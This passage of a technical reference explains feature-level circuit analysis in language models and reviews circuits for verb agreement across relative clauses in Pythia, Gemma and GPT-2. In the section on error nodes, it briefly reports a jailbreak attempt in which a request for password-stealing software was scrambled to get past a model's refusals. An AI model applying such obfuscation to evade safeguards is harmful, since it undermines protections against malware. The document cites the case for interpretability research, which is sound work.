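# Mechanisms found by feature-level circuit analysis in language models

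## Attention heads, features and two ways of drawing a circuit

A language model such as GPT-2 takes text and returns a score for every word or word fragment that could come next. Training sets the model's millions or billions of numerical weights without anyone specifying what each one is for. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work this out after training. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes the aim as reverse-engineering learned parameters into algorithms that a person can follow. Researchers often study one behaviour at a time. They pick something the model does reliably, such as preferring "are" to "is" after a plural subject, and look for the internal parts that produce it. Those parts and the connections between them make up a circuit.

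Researchers choose which parts of a model to use as the units of a circuit. Early circuits for language models used attention heads, of which GPT-2 small, a much-studied model, has 144. Since 2023, researchers have also drawn circuits with sparse features, which are directions in the model's activations that a second network learns to pick out. They have now drawn both kinds of circuit for several behaviours, so we can ask whether they learned something about how the model works by using features or mostly gave new names to steps they already knew.

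### Inside a transformer

Nearly all of these models are transformers. A transformer splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which in GPT-2 small is a list of 768 numbers. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so the stream at any depth is the original vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the stream a communication channel because it does no processing of its own. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits, one raw score per token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

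The adding matters because we can ask how much each term contributed to a sum.

Layers come in two kinds. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process information within one position, while attention layers move it between positions (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*). An MLP layer multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to produce the output it adds to the stream. The numbers between the two multiplications are its neurons. An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel, each adding its own output to the stream.

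A head's work divides into two operations. The first settles where the head looks. From the stream at the current position i the head computes a query, and from the stream at each position j up to and including i it computes a key. The dot product of the two is the attention score:

score_ij = (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j)

Here x_i is the residual stream at position i, and W_Q and W_K are weight matrices belonging to the head. A standard function, the softmax, turns the scores into weights A_ij that sum to one. These weights are the attention pattern. The second operation settles what the head copies. It computes a value from each position, averages the values using those weights, and maps the average back into the stream:

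output_i = Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j

Elhage and colleagues stress that one pair of matrices in an attention head determines the source position and a separate pair determines what information moves from it. They call the first pair the QK circuit and the second the OV circuit.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". In small models that consist only of attention layers, a head at the second "Aunt" attends back to "Sally" and copies it as the prediction. The head attends to "Sally" because it came directly after an earlier "Aunt", and this reason is more interesting than the copying. A researcher could know every detail of the OV circuit here without knowing why the head attended to "Sally".

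### Why heads and neurons make awkward units

Neurons are hard to use as the parts of a circuit because a single neuron typically responds to many concepts. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, give the usual explanation, superposition: a model has to represent far more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many concepts. They add that neurons are often non-zero, which makes it hard to tell when one is "on".

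The residual stream also has limited space. Elhage and colleagues calculate that at layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one.

Attention heads have a similar capacity limit. A model has a fixed number of them, each works in a small subspace (often 64 or 128 dimensions), and the text they handle includes code, recipes and legal prose. Ameisen and colleagues say that large components such as heads and MLP blocks play many unrelated roles across this range, but they state this as a general observation and do not measure it. If they are right, "this head copies names" describes what the head does on prompts about names, and it may do something else entirely on other text. Even on those prompts, a head-level account can establish that a head carries information the model needs from one token to another without showing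 what that information is.

### Sparse features, transcoders and what they miss

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt at better units. It is a separate network, which researchers train on a model's activations after the model itself is finished. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write its output as

x = Σ_i f_i(x) v_i + b + ε(x)

where x is an activation, for instance the residual stream at one position. Each v_i is a fixed direction of unit length, and these directions are the features. The coefficient f_i(x) gives the strength with which feature i is active on this input. It is never negative and nearly always zero. The vector b is a constant, and ε(x) is whatever the SAE failed to rebuild. So the activation at "teachers" might come out as 2.1 times a direction for plural nouns, plus 0.8 times a direction for professions, plus the constant, plus a remainder.

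The coefficients come from a single layer, f = ReLU(W_E x + b_E), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimises the squared size of the remainder, to encourage accuracy, plus a penalty on the sum of the coefficients, λ Σ f_i, to encourage using few features at a time. A dictionary (the whole set of features for one place in the model) needs many more features than the activation has dimensions. Marks and colleagues used 64 times as many for Pythia-70M, a small open model.

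Interpreting a feature is a separate step from this procedure. A person or another language model looks at the texts on which the feature is most active and the output tokens it makes more likely. Marks and colleagues asked people to rate the interpretability of neurons and features from 0 to 100. Random neurons averaged 33, random features 53, and the most influential features in one of their grammar circuits 62. The features scored clearly higher than the neurons, but still some way below 100. The raters were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, and they often labelled features by topic and overlooked grammar, although the task was grammatical.

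In the Pythia dictionaries for attention layers, the features account for between 83 and 92 per cent of the variance in the activations, leaving the rest in the remainder ε(x). Dropping the remainder would mean studying a damaged model, so Marks and colleagues keep it in the circuit as an error node, which has effects but no interpretation. This is usually tolerable, but not in a case that Ameisen and colleagues describe, in which a request for password-stealing software was scrambled to get past the model's refusals. The model refused anyway, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

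SAEs have a further difficulty with MLP layers. With one SAE before the layer and another after it, the layer's non-linear function sits between the two sets of features, so no fixed weight connects a feature on one side to a feature on the other. A transcoder avoids this by replacing the layer. It has the same form as an SAE, but learns to predict the MLP's output from its input. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* that an earlier feature contributes to a transcoder feature by its own activation times a number that depends only on the learned weights. That number is the same on every input, so an earlier feature that helps switch on a later one in one sentence will push it in the same direction in any other sentence where the earlier feature is active.

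In a later variant, the cross-layer transcoder, each feature can contribute to the outputs of all subsequent MLP layers, which makes the graphs smaller. These transcoders are still approximations. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP layers of an 18-layer model with their largest one, the altered model's most likely next token matched the original's on half of a set of prompts. The set excluded prompts where the original predicted the next token incorrectly or with very high confidence.

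### Estimating effects from gradients

Given a pile of active features, which ones matter for the behaviour, and which feed which? The literature has two main answers.

Marks and colleagues start from a pair of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and a measure m of the model's preference. Theirs is log P("are") − log P("is"). This equals the difference between the two logits, because the normalising term in the two log-probabilities cancels. Most circuit studies use such a logit difference, usually as the score for the right answer minus the score for the wrong one. The indirect effect of a node a is the change in m when the model runs on the first prompt with that one node set to the value it has on the second:

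IE = m(x_clean | do(a = a_patch)) − m(x_clean)

The "do" marks an intervention: the researcher overwrites the node and lets everything after it recompute. To measure this exactly takes a separate run of the model for every node, and there can be thousands. So Marks and colleagues estimate it from the gradient, the slope of m with respect to a:

IE ≈ ∇_a m · (a_patch − a_clean)

Two forward runs and one backward pass give the estimate for all nodes at once.

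As an invented example, suppose a plural-subject feature has activation 0 on "The teacher" and 3 on "The teachers", and that m rises at a rate of 0.4 per unit of activation when the activation is 0. The estimated effect is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. If forcing the feature to 3 on "The teacher" raises m from −2.0 to −0.9, the true effect is 1.1, which is close to the estimate.

The estimate fails when the slope at the starting point differs too much from the slope over the rest of the range. Suppose a later threshold keeps m constant until the activation passes 1, after which m rises by 0.5 per unit. The true effect of going from 0 to 3 is 1.0, but the slope at 0 is zero, so the estimate is zero and the feature drops out of the circuit. Marks and colleagues found such underestimates in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. To correct them, they average the slope over ten evenly spaced points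 between the two values. In the example, seven of the ten points lie above the threshold, so the average slope is 0.35 and the estimate becomes 1.05. This method takes more computation, and they use it for their main results.

The method scores edges the same way. The weight of an edge from node u to a later node d is the gradient of m with respect to d, times the gradient of d with respect to u, times the change in u, with all nodes between u and d held constant. The method removes nodes and edges that score below a chosen threshold. The gradients run through queries and keys as well as values, so a feature that matters only because it changes where a head attends still receives a score. However, the score does not separate this effect from copying.

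### Adding up exact contributions

Ge and colleagues, and later Ameisen and colleagues, instead run the model once on a prompt, record the attention pattern, and treat it as fixed. Once they also fix the normalisation steps and replace the MLP layers with transcoders, the input to every feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, token embeddings and error nodes. An edge is one term of that sum, equal to the activation of the source times the weight of the path to the target.

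Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a feature on an earlier token has activation 4, a head gives that token an attention weight of 0.5, and the fixed weight from the feature through the head's value and output matrices to some later feature is 0.6. The contribution is 4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.2. If everything else adds up to 0.3, the later feature receives 1.5, and 80 per cent of it came by this path. This calculation is exact and needs only one prompt. Ge and colleagues also prove that, in a graph they have pruned, the contributions that start from its end points (tokens, positions) add up exactly to the activation being explained.

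The sums are exact only for a model with transcoders inside it, and transcoders are approximations, so the error comes from them rather than from the arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their substitute model can reproduce the original's output on a prompt through a different mechanism, so they treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by perturbing features in the original model. Across pairs of features, the influence shown in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching off the earlier feature. When they compared the same perturbation in both models, the results were similar one layer later and diverged over further layers. The graphs also show only features that were active, so researchers have to look separately for features that matter because something suppressed them.

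For the tasks in this reference, a bigger limitation is that fixing the attention pattern leaves unexplained why a head attends where it does. In the example, the 0.5 was given without explanation. On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the method of Ameisen and colleagues found direct links from "Sally" to the prediction of "Sally" but nothing about the word "Aunt". They concede that this could even count as a step backwards from earlier work on heads. A second calculation can explain attention scores by splitting each one into contributions from pairs of features, and Ge and colleagues do this for the heads that turn out to matter. Their graphs describe single inputs, which they name as a limitation because the analysis of one sentence might not apply to another.

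### Scoring a circuit

A circuit is a claim that some parts of the model produce a behavior and the rest could be removed. Researchers test this claim by removing parts in one of several ways. Ablation replaces a node's activation with zero or with its average over a dataset. Using zero is crude because it may put the model in a state it never reaches on its own. Using the average keeps what all the prompts have in common (for instance, that a verb comes next) and removes what is specific to the current one. Noising replaces the activation with its value on an altered prompt. This is more targeted than ablation, since if the prompts differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, any change in the output must be due to number. The indirect effect defined above is noising applied to one node.

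Marks and colleagues define the faithfulness of a circuit C as

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(M) is the average score of the whole model, m(C) is the score with every node outside the circuit set to its average value, and m(∅) is the score with all nodes set to their averages. If the full model has a logit difference of 4.0, the empty circuit 0.5 and the circuit 3.3, faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5), or 0.8. The value can exceed 1 because a circuit may leave out parts of the model that lower the score.

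A circuit can score well on this measure and still be only one of two mechanisms that each suffice. Completeness checks for this by computing the same fraction with the circuit ablated and everything else kept. The ideal is 0, meaning that none of the performance survives. Ablation can make a part that does real work look dispensable, because later components sometimes take over when an earlier one is removed. Ge and colleagues call these backup behaviours and count it as an advantage that their sums involve no ablation.

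### Relabelling, refinement and added mechanism

A feature circuit could score 0.9 on faithfulness and still describe the same steps as a head-level circuit from years earlier, so a high score doesn't show that features taught us anything new. Comparing the two accounts requires a different method. This reference uses its own, which sorts each finding into one of three classes.

Suppose a model completes "Anna keeps her keys in the drawer. To find her keys, Anna opens the" with "drawer", and in the head-level circuit one head at the last position attends to "drawer" and copies it. A feature circuit could relabel this account, refine it or add a mechanism to it. It would only relabel the account if it showed a "drawer" feature at the earlier word and, after the head, a feature that promotes "drawer", since these are the same steps under new names. It would refine the account if it showed that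 the head selects the word for a place where something is stored, when the head-level circuit left open whether the head was selecting the most recent noun. It would add a mechanism if it showed a step, route or variable absent from the head-level account, such as a second path that moves the location first to the word "keys" and from there to the last position. An intervention would also have to confirm the added mechanism, which here means that blocking the second path changes the answer.

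The strongest evidence comes from interventions that don't use the dictionary. One can rewrite the prompt so that the storage place and the most recent noun are different words, or swap a head's entire output between two prompts, and measure the logit difference. Neither test uses features, so a flaw in the dictionary cannot produce the result. Switching off a feature inside the original model is weaker evidence, since the direction and its label both come from the SAE or transcoder, and an untested arrow in a graph is weaker still.

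Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". They found features that were active on some of the prompts, but none that was active on all twelve. Larger dictionaries tended to give narrower features. Two prompts can therefore activate different features either because the model treats them differently or because the dictionary split one concept into several features.

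## The feature circuit for verb agreement across a relative clause

English verbs agree with their subjects in number, so "the girl" takes "has" and "the girls" takes "have". The subject can be several words away from its verb. In "The girls that the teacher sees", the noun nearest to the upcoming verb is the singular "teacher", but the verb must agree with "girls". A model that followed the nearest noun would predict "has". To predict "have", it must use the number of "girls", four positions back, and ignore "teacher".

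Marks and colleagues tested their method on agreement by drawing feature circuits for it in Pythia-70M and in Gemma-2-2B, a larger open model from Google with 26 layers. They trained the SAEs for Pythia themselves. For Gemma they used Gemma Scope, a published set of SAEs with 16,384 features each.

### Four structures and one changed word

The prompts follow four templates, which they adapted from work by Finlayson and colleagues (2021). Each prompt stops just before the verb.

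| Structure | Example prompt | Subject of the coming verb | Verb forms compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | parents | is / are |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | managers | likes / like |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | athlete | does / do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | secretaries | has / have |

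Every prompt has a partner that differs only in whether the verb's subject is singular or plural. For the original prompt "The girl that the teacher sees" and its partner "The girls that the teacher sees", the measure is m = log P("have") − log P("has"), so a node scores highly if its value on the partner prompt pushes the model from "has" towards "have".

This comparison leaves out everything the two prompts have in common. A node's estimated effect is a slope multiplied by the change in its activation, so a feature that is equally active on both prompts scores exactly zero, even if the model could not do the task without it. The circuit therefore cannot include a feature that detects only that "teacher" is singular, or only that a relative clause has begun.

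Because the words in each template have fixed roles, Marks and colleagues can average each node's effect over many sentences and count the same feature at two positions as two nodes.

### Word by word through Pythia's circuit

The circuit for agreement across a relative clause is small enough to annotate by hand. In Pythia, it has 86 nodes, of which 69 are features and 17 are error nodes. They occur at only three of the example's six words, "girl/girls", "that" and "sees".

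The opening "The" cannot hold a node. The two prompts are identical up to that point, and the model reads from left to right.

"Girl/girls" has 48 features and 8 error nodes, spread from the embeddings (the vectors each token starts with) up to layer 4. Marks and colleagues showed each node's label in a 2025 conference talk, and the labels suggest that grammatical number starts out as a property of particular words. The embeddings and early MLP layers have features for "boys", "women", "mothers", "athletes" and "doctors". A "doctors" feature does nothing on a sentence about girls, but it is in the circuit because the circuit averages over many sentences, some of them about doctors. Features with more general labels, such as plural nouns, animate plural nouns and plural subjects, also appear, increasingly in later layers.

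The circuit has 5 features and 4 error nodes at "that", in layers 2 and 3. One feature, in an attention layer's output, is active on plural nouns and the verb phrases attached to them. Another is active on tokens that come after plural nouns. A third is for relative pronouns, and a fourth is for both prepositions and relative pronouns. Since all these nodes affect the verb, and only the number of "girl/girls" differs between the prompts, some information about the noun's number must have reached "that" by layer 3.

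"The" and "teacher" have no nodes above the threshold. These words are the same in both prompts, so they could have nodes only if the model stored the grammatical number of "girls" at those positions.

The circuit has 16 features and 5 error nodes at "sees" in layers 4 and 5, the last two layers. Some features are active at the end of plural noun phrases and make plural verbs more likely. Most of the others directly promote verb forms, some plural and some singular. Marks and colleagues call these verb form discriminators.

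### The direct pathway and the boundary pathway

Marks and colleagues read two routes from this circuit, which we can call the direct pathway and the boundary pathway.

In the direct pathway, some features detect the subject's number and feed into others that promote matching verbs. The promoting features are generic and respond to anything that predicts a particular verb ending. Many of them also appear in the circuit for simple agreement, where the noun stands right before the verb. But in the relative-clause sentence, an attention layer must also copy the subject's number from "girls" to "sees".

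The boundary pathway starts from the same noun features but goes through the clause. Features on "that" detect the start of a relative clause, and features on "sees" detect its end. Both help carry the grammatical number of "girls" to the position where the model predicts the verb. Marks and colleagues call both kinds of feature boundary detectors.

The circuit supports only part of that description. A feature that is active on every relative pronoun, with an activation of 3 after both "girl" and "girls", has a score of zero because its activation does not change. If its activation were 3 after "girl" and 3.4 after "girls", it would have a score, but only because of the 0.4 difference, which depends on number. Every boundary detector in the circuit must therefore also vary with the number of the subject. The scores support the claim that number information passes through the word "that",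 but they do not show that it goes there because "that" opens a clause. The evidence for the role of the clause is the features' labels, which come from reading texts on which the features are active.

Conversely, the method would miss a pure clause marker in these pairs, because the clause is the same in both prompts. Such a marker might well matter, since it could act on queries and keys and so direct attention from "sees" to the right noun.

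The circuit also doesn't show which attention heads move the grammatical number. Each attention dictionary covers the combined output of all the heads in a layer, so a feature can show that the number arrived in layer 4 but not which head brought it. Other researchers have looked for the heads and neurons directly. For instance, *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reduces agreement in the larger Pythia-1B to 18 neurons and a single head.

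### One circuit for clauses and prepositional phrases

The circuit for agreement across a prepositional phrase, as in "The secretaries near the cars", is similar to the one for relative clauses. Marks and colleagues report that the two circuits share over 85 per cent of their features in both Pythia and Gemma, and conclude that the models handle the two structures in mostly the same way.

A relative clause has its own verb and usually its own subject, while a prepositional phrase has neither. But a model can find the right subject for "have" without distinguishing the two. It needs to detect that a phrase describing the subject has started and rule out the nouns inside that phrase. If the same features serve for both structures, the model may represent something like "a modifier of the subject begins here", which is more abstract than either construction.

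The 85 per cent figure is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because 64 of the 69 features in Pythia's relative-clause circuit are on the noun or the last word, and only 5 are on "that". Two circuits could share all 64 and none of the 5 and still overlap by more than 90 per cent. The individual features are better evidence. Marks and colleagues say that many of the same features detect both prepositions and relative clauses, such as the Pythia feature for "prepositions and relative pronouns".

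They also found less overlap with the circuits for simple agreement and for agreement within a relative clause, where no phrase comes between subject and verb. Both of those circuits run directly from number features at the noun to verb features in later layers. This fits the idea that the models process the interrupting phrase separately, although the comparison is rough because they used different thresholds for the circuits. In Pythia, a node needed an effect of 0.1 to enter either circuit with an interrupting phrase, and 0.2 to enter the other two. In Gemma, the threshold was 0.073 for agreement across a relative clause and 0.5 for the other three structures. The Pythia figure is therefore a cleaner comparison than Gemma's 85 per cent, which compares two circuits with very different thresholds.

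### Noun-phrase number trackers in Gemma

Gemma's relative-clause circuit has the same two pathways and another kind of feature, which Marks and colleagues call a noun-phrase number tracker. It detects the number of the noun that heads a phrase and stays active until the phrase ends. "The girls that the teacher sees" is one noun phrase headed by "girls", so the plural tracker should be active from "girls" to "sees". Trackers promote verbs of the matching number wherever they are active, most strongly on the last word of the phrase, just before the main verb.

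These features are in the residual stream in the middle of the model, between about layers 11 and 18. Marks and colleagues show an example from layer 12 that is active on the words of noun phrases with a plural head but inactive on a singular phrase nested inside. In our sentence, it would be active on "girls" and "that", inactive on "the teacher", and active again on "sees".

Each position in a transformer has its own residual stream, so the tracker on "sees" cannot simply continue from the word before, where it was off. An attention layer has to retrieve the number again from "girls", "that" or some other earlier word. The model also needs a way to tell that, for predicting the next verb, "sees" belongs to the outer phrase and "teacher" to the inner one. The examples show that Gemma makes this distinction, but not how.

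If the label is right, the tracker is a kind of variable that a head-level analysis could easily miss. A head-level circuit shows that information moved from "girls" to "sees". A tracker would be a running record of the grammatical number of the current phrase, even at words where no verb is due. It is harder to say whether Pythia lacks one. Pythia is a much smaller model, but its dictionaries are also different, and one of its features on "that" has a rather similar label (plural nouns and attached verb phrases). Its circuit has no nodes on "the" and "teacher", but this shows only that nothing there passed the threshold.

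### How much of the behaviour the circuits account for

Marks and colleagues measured faithfulness on sentences they had not used to find the circuits. They compared feature circuits with neuron circuits found in the same way, and varied the threshold to get circuits of different sizes.

| | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Feature-circuit nodes that give most of the performance | about 100 | about 500 |
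| Neurons that give half of it | about 1,500 | about 50,000 |
| Nodes in the annotated relative-clause circuit | 86 | 223 |
| Faithfulness of the annotated circuit | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The top two rows support using features as units. A feature circuit is at least 15 times smaller than a neuron circuit in Pythia and 100 times smaller in Gemma. Feature circuits also do better on completeness. Ablating only a few of their nodes removes the model's ability to do the task, while doing the same with neurons requires ablating hundreds in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

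The comparison has two caveats. First, the feature circuits include error nodes, each of which is a whole vector that may contain many features' worth of information. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this gives the feature circuits an unfair advantage, and they also give results without error nodes. Second, they use "neuron" for any single coordinate of an activation, including coordinates of the residual stream and of attention outputs. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) instead uses activations inside the MLP layers, which are neurons in the usual sense, and reports circuits that perform as well as SAE circuits of equal sparsity.

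The bottom two rows matter more for understanding how the model does the task. The pathways, boundary detectors and trackers all come from the annotated circuits, which reproduce about a fifth of the performance. Marks and colleagues chose the smallest circuit that scored above 0.2 because somebody had to read and label every node. Most of what the model does here therefore lies in unlabeled nodes.

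For the relative clause alone, 86 nodes give about a fifth of Pythia's performance (0.21), while about 100 nodes give most of it on average across the four structures. The gap may arise because the average includes two structures in which the subject comes directly before the verb.

All the faithfulness scores also leave out the first third of the circuit. Early nodes tend to respond to particular words, and the test sentences contain different words from the sentences used to find the circuit, so an early node might be missing only because a word like "doctors" had not appeared before. In an earlier version of the paper, which covered only Pythia, Marks and colleagues began the measurement at layer 2 of 6. The features for "boys" and "athletes" therefore go largely untested, and the scores measure what happens after the model has identified the noun as plural.

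The sizes may depend on how the method estimates effects. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, reran the Pythia analysis with a different estimate, relevance patching. Like the gradient method, relevance patching multiplies the change in a node's activation by a coefficient, but it takes the coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network by fixed rules. These rules treat some non-linear parts, such as the scaling factor in normalisation, as constants. On another task in Pythia-70M, the new estimates for MLP outputs had a correlation of 0.97 with effects measured by intervention, compared with 0.51 for the gradient method.

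For agreement, the rerun used the SAEs of Marks and colleagues and three of the four structures, leaving out the simple one. Circuits were found on 300 sentences and tested on 100 others. About 100 features again gave most of the performance, and about 1,500 neurons gave half. Faithfulness was about the same as with the method that averages the gradient over ten points, which needs more compute. The circuit sizes are therefore not a by-product of one way of estimating effects, but they could still be a by-product of the SAEs, the templates or the missing first third, since the rerun shares all of these. The rerun also compares scores rather than labels, so it doesn't test whether a feature labeled as a boundary detector detects boundaries.

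### What the error nodes carry

A fifth of the nodes in Pythia's annotated circuit are error nodes. Marks and colleagues could not interpret them, so they sorted them by position or by the groups they already belonged to. When they removed the residual stream error nodes, the circuits performed much worse, and circuits of any size no longer approached the full model's performance. Removing the error nodes in the attention and MLP layers did less harm, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found the same.

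Some of this damage is unrelated to agreement. On ordinary text, replacing Pythia's residual stream after one layer with the SAE's reconstruction raises the model's loss (its average error in predicting the next token) by between 0.24 and 0.58, depending on the layer, which is enough to make the model worse at most things. Replacing an attention output raises the loss by at most 0.05.

Kutsyk, Hua and colleagues, in *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, first repeated the faithfulness measurement on Gemma's relative-clause circuit, using the plain gradient to select nodes and looking at single prompts instead of the average. Many scores fell far outside the range from 0 to 1 because, on some prompts, the model had little preference for either verb form. If the whole model scores 0.5 on such a prompt, the empty circuit 0.4 and the circuit 1.4, the faithfulness is (1.4 − 0.4) / (0.5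 − 0.4) = 10.

They therefore kept only the 16,433 of 50,538 prompts on which the model clearly preferred the right verb. The average faithfulness of a circuit of about 1,000 nodes fell from 0.83 to 0.53. The circuit worked well on about half of the remaining prompts and failed almost completely on the other half. Marks and colleagues define faithfulness as a ratio of average scores, so a few tiny denominators could not inflate their figures in the same way. But a split like this makes any average hard to interpret, because a circuit that scores 0.5 may contain half of one mechanism or all of a mechanism that the model uses on half of the sentences.

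The largest error nodes are at the last word of the clause. In the circuit that Marks and colleagues drew, attention moves the subject's number there at about layer 16. Kutsyk and colleagues noticed that an error node in layer 17 feeds directly into a "plural subject" feature in layer 18, the most influential feature in the circuit up to that point. In earlier layers the error nodes mostly feed other error nodes, and after layer 18 their influence drops sharply. This suggested that the error nodes contain partly built versions of the "plural subject" feature. A model can build a feature over several layers, each adding a part, and an SAE trained on one layer may have no feature for an individual part.

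Kutsyk and colleagues tested this by ablation. Setting the residual error nodes at the last word to their averages, in all but the last two layers, reduced faithfulness to 0.13. They then restored selected features to their values in the undamaged model. Restoring only the "plural subject" feature did not fully repair the damage, which suggests that the error nodes do more than build that feature. Restoring about 25 features in layers 18 and 19 brought faithfulness back to between 0.75 and 0.85, while restoring features in layers 16 and 17 made little difference. In a separate experiment, ablating only the error nodes of layers 11 to 18 reduced faithfulness to about 0.3.

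Most of what the error nodes contribute seems to pass through a fairly small set of readable features. It is less clear what the nodes contain. They might hold ordinary features that the SAEs failed to learn, but then a dozen SAEs in successive layers would all have to miss the same features in a very common grammatical task. A reader of the post suggested that the nodes might carry no information about the sentence, and that removing them matters only because it gives later layers input unlike what they normally receive. Kutsyk replied that swapping in the error nodes from the partner prompt makes the partner's verb more likely, so they must contain something about number. That seems a good answer, although both explanations could be partly true. The team tried to settle the question by training a dictionary that spans several layers, but could not get the training to work. They describe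 all their results as preliminary.

Layers 11 to 18 also contain Gemma's number trackers. The trackers may be the part of a larger number signal that the SAEs captured, with the rest left in the error nodes, but these experiments don't test that.

### Measured effects and labels from reading

The evidence for the annotated circuit varies considerably between claims about individual nodes, what they represent, and how they connect.

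There is good evidence that individual nodes affect the verb. Marks and colleagues compared their estimates of each node's effect with interventions on 30 relative-clause sentences in Pythia, replacing one node at a time and recomputing the model's output. The estimates made by averaging the gradient over several points agreed well with the measured effects, for both features and error nodes.

Annotators label nodes mostly by reading examples, and Marks and colleagues warn that different annotators may choose different labels. The labels for the verb form discriminators are fairly reliable because they describe an effect on the output, which the intervention also measures. The labels for the noun number detectors are nearly as reliable. The two inputs in each pair differ only in the noun's number, so a feature on "girls" with a large effect must be responding to that difference, whatever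 else it responds to.

The boundary detectors don't have this protection, because the pairs never change the boundary. Testing them would require prompts in which the boundary varies. In "The girls said that the teacher sees", the word "that" opens a clause outside the subject, so a feature that marks modifiers of the subject should be inactive there. A feature that responds only to the word "that" would be active both there and in a relative clause. The tracker's label has the same weakness, because it is based on where the feature is active. Testing it would require switching the feature off in the middle of the phrase and checking whether the verb at the end changes.

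The pathways depend on the connections, which Marks and colleagues estimated from gradients. Their total effect for each group of nodes is a sum of separate estimates, and the joint effect can be quite different when nodes compensate for each other. The boundary pathway could be tested more directly in Pythia by running the model on "The girls that the teacher sees", holding all nine nodes on "that" at the values they have after "girl", and measuring how far the preference for "have" falls. If the preference barely fell, the subject's number would be reaching "sees" by the direct pathway or through nodes outside the annotated circuit.

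## What heads and neurons show about verb agreement

Studies of attention heads and neurons provide evidence on two questions about verb agreement that the feature circuit does not answer. The first is which attention head carries the subject's number to the verb. The second is whether "that" matters because it opens a clause or only because the number passes through it. Some of this evidence is older than the first feature circuits.

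### Two patterns of neurons in GPT-2

In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021), Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues looked for the neurons behind verb agreement. They tested five sizes of GPT-2 and two other models on six sentence structures, with 300 prompts for each, using templates that Marks and colleagues later adapted. They set one neuron at a time to the value it takes when the subject changes number, then measured how far the odds shifted from the right verb to the wrong one.

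In GPT-2, when the subject comes directly before the verb, the effects of the strongest neurons grow from layer to layer up to the top. If anything separates the two, even a single adverb as in "The kids gently admire", the effects peak in the first layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then fall to zero. Transformer-XL, which also reads from left to right, shows the same two patterns, while XLNet, which learns from many reorderings of each sentence, shows one pattern for all structures.

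Finlayson and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 has two distinct agreement mechanisms. The curves are indirect evidence for that, because a model with a single way of representing grammatical number could also produce two curves if it had to copy the number to a later word in only one of the two cases.

They also tested the relative-clause sentences without "that" ("The farmer the parents love"), and the curves hardly changed. GPT-2 therefore probably does not need to store grammatical number at the word "that" before passing it on to the verb, although averages over a whole layer could hide a change in the path this information takes.

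Finlayson and colleagues found no consistent result for attention heads. In GPT-2 small, the heads' effects were negative about as often as positive and nearly cancelled out, so the researchers suspected noise. They noted that earlier work had found no simple connection between attention weights and syntax. But a head that copies number can attend just as strongly to "farmer" as to "farmers", as long as it copies different information from each.

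### One head for English and Spanish

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, found a head of this kind in Gemma 2B, which predates the Gemma-2-2B that Marks and colleagues studied. Their English prompts had the form "The executive that embarrassed the manager", each with a plural partner. They ran the model on the plural prompt, replaced the value of one part of the model with its value from the singular prompt, and measured how far the model's preference moved from "have" to "has".

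The search for the components that carry the subject's number started with the residual stream at each word, moved to whole attention and MLP layers, and ended with individual heads at the last word. The number reaches the last word mainly through attention layer 13, where head 7 (L13H7) has the largest effect. L17H4 also helps produce the correct verb, while L17H7 makes the wrong verb more likely.

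Most of the direct effect on the choice of verb form comes from MLP layers that run after L13H7, especially from neuron 2069 in the layer 13 MLP. Neurons in this model can be positive or negative. Neuron 2069 promotes "are" and "were" when it is positive, and "is", "has" and "was" when it is negative. Ferrando and Costa-jussà multiplied the head's output by the neuron's input weights and got positive values for plural subjects and negative values for singular ones, so the head's output has the right sign to make the neuron promote the matching verb form.

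The same three heads have the same roles in Spanish sentences such as "El ingeniero que ayudó al cantante" ("The engineer who helped the singer"). The comparison is slightly loose because making the Spanish subject plural also changes the article and the verb in the relative clause, so the model can get the subject's number from several words.

A second test, by Ferrando and Costa-jussà, is more persuasive. They took the head's outputs on 50 English sentences and computed the direction along which those outputs vary most, which separates singular from plural subjects. Adding this direction to the head's output on Spanish sentences with singular subjects made the plural verb more likely than the singular one, and subtracting it on sentences with plural subjects did the reverse. The other likely next words stayed mostly the same. The test shows that later layers use this direction in both languages.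 It doesn't show how much they normally use it, because the added vector was scaled to the length of the head's whole output. The test covers one model and two languages.

### Agreement during training

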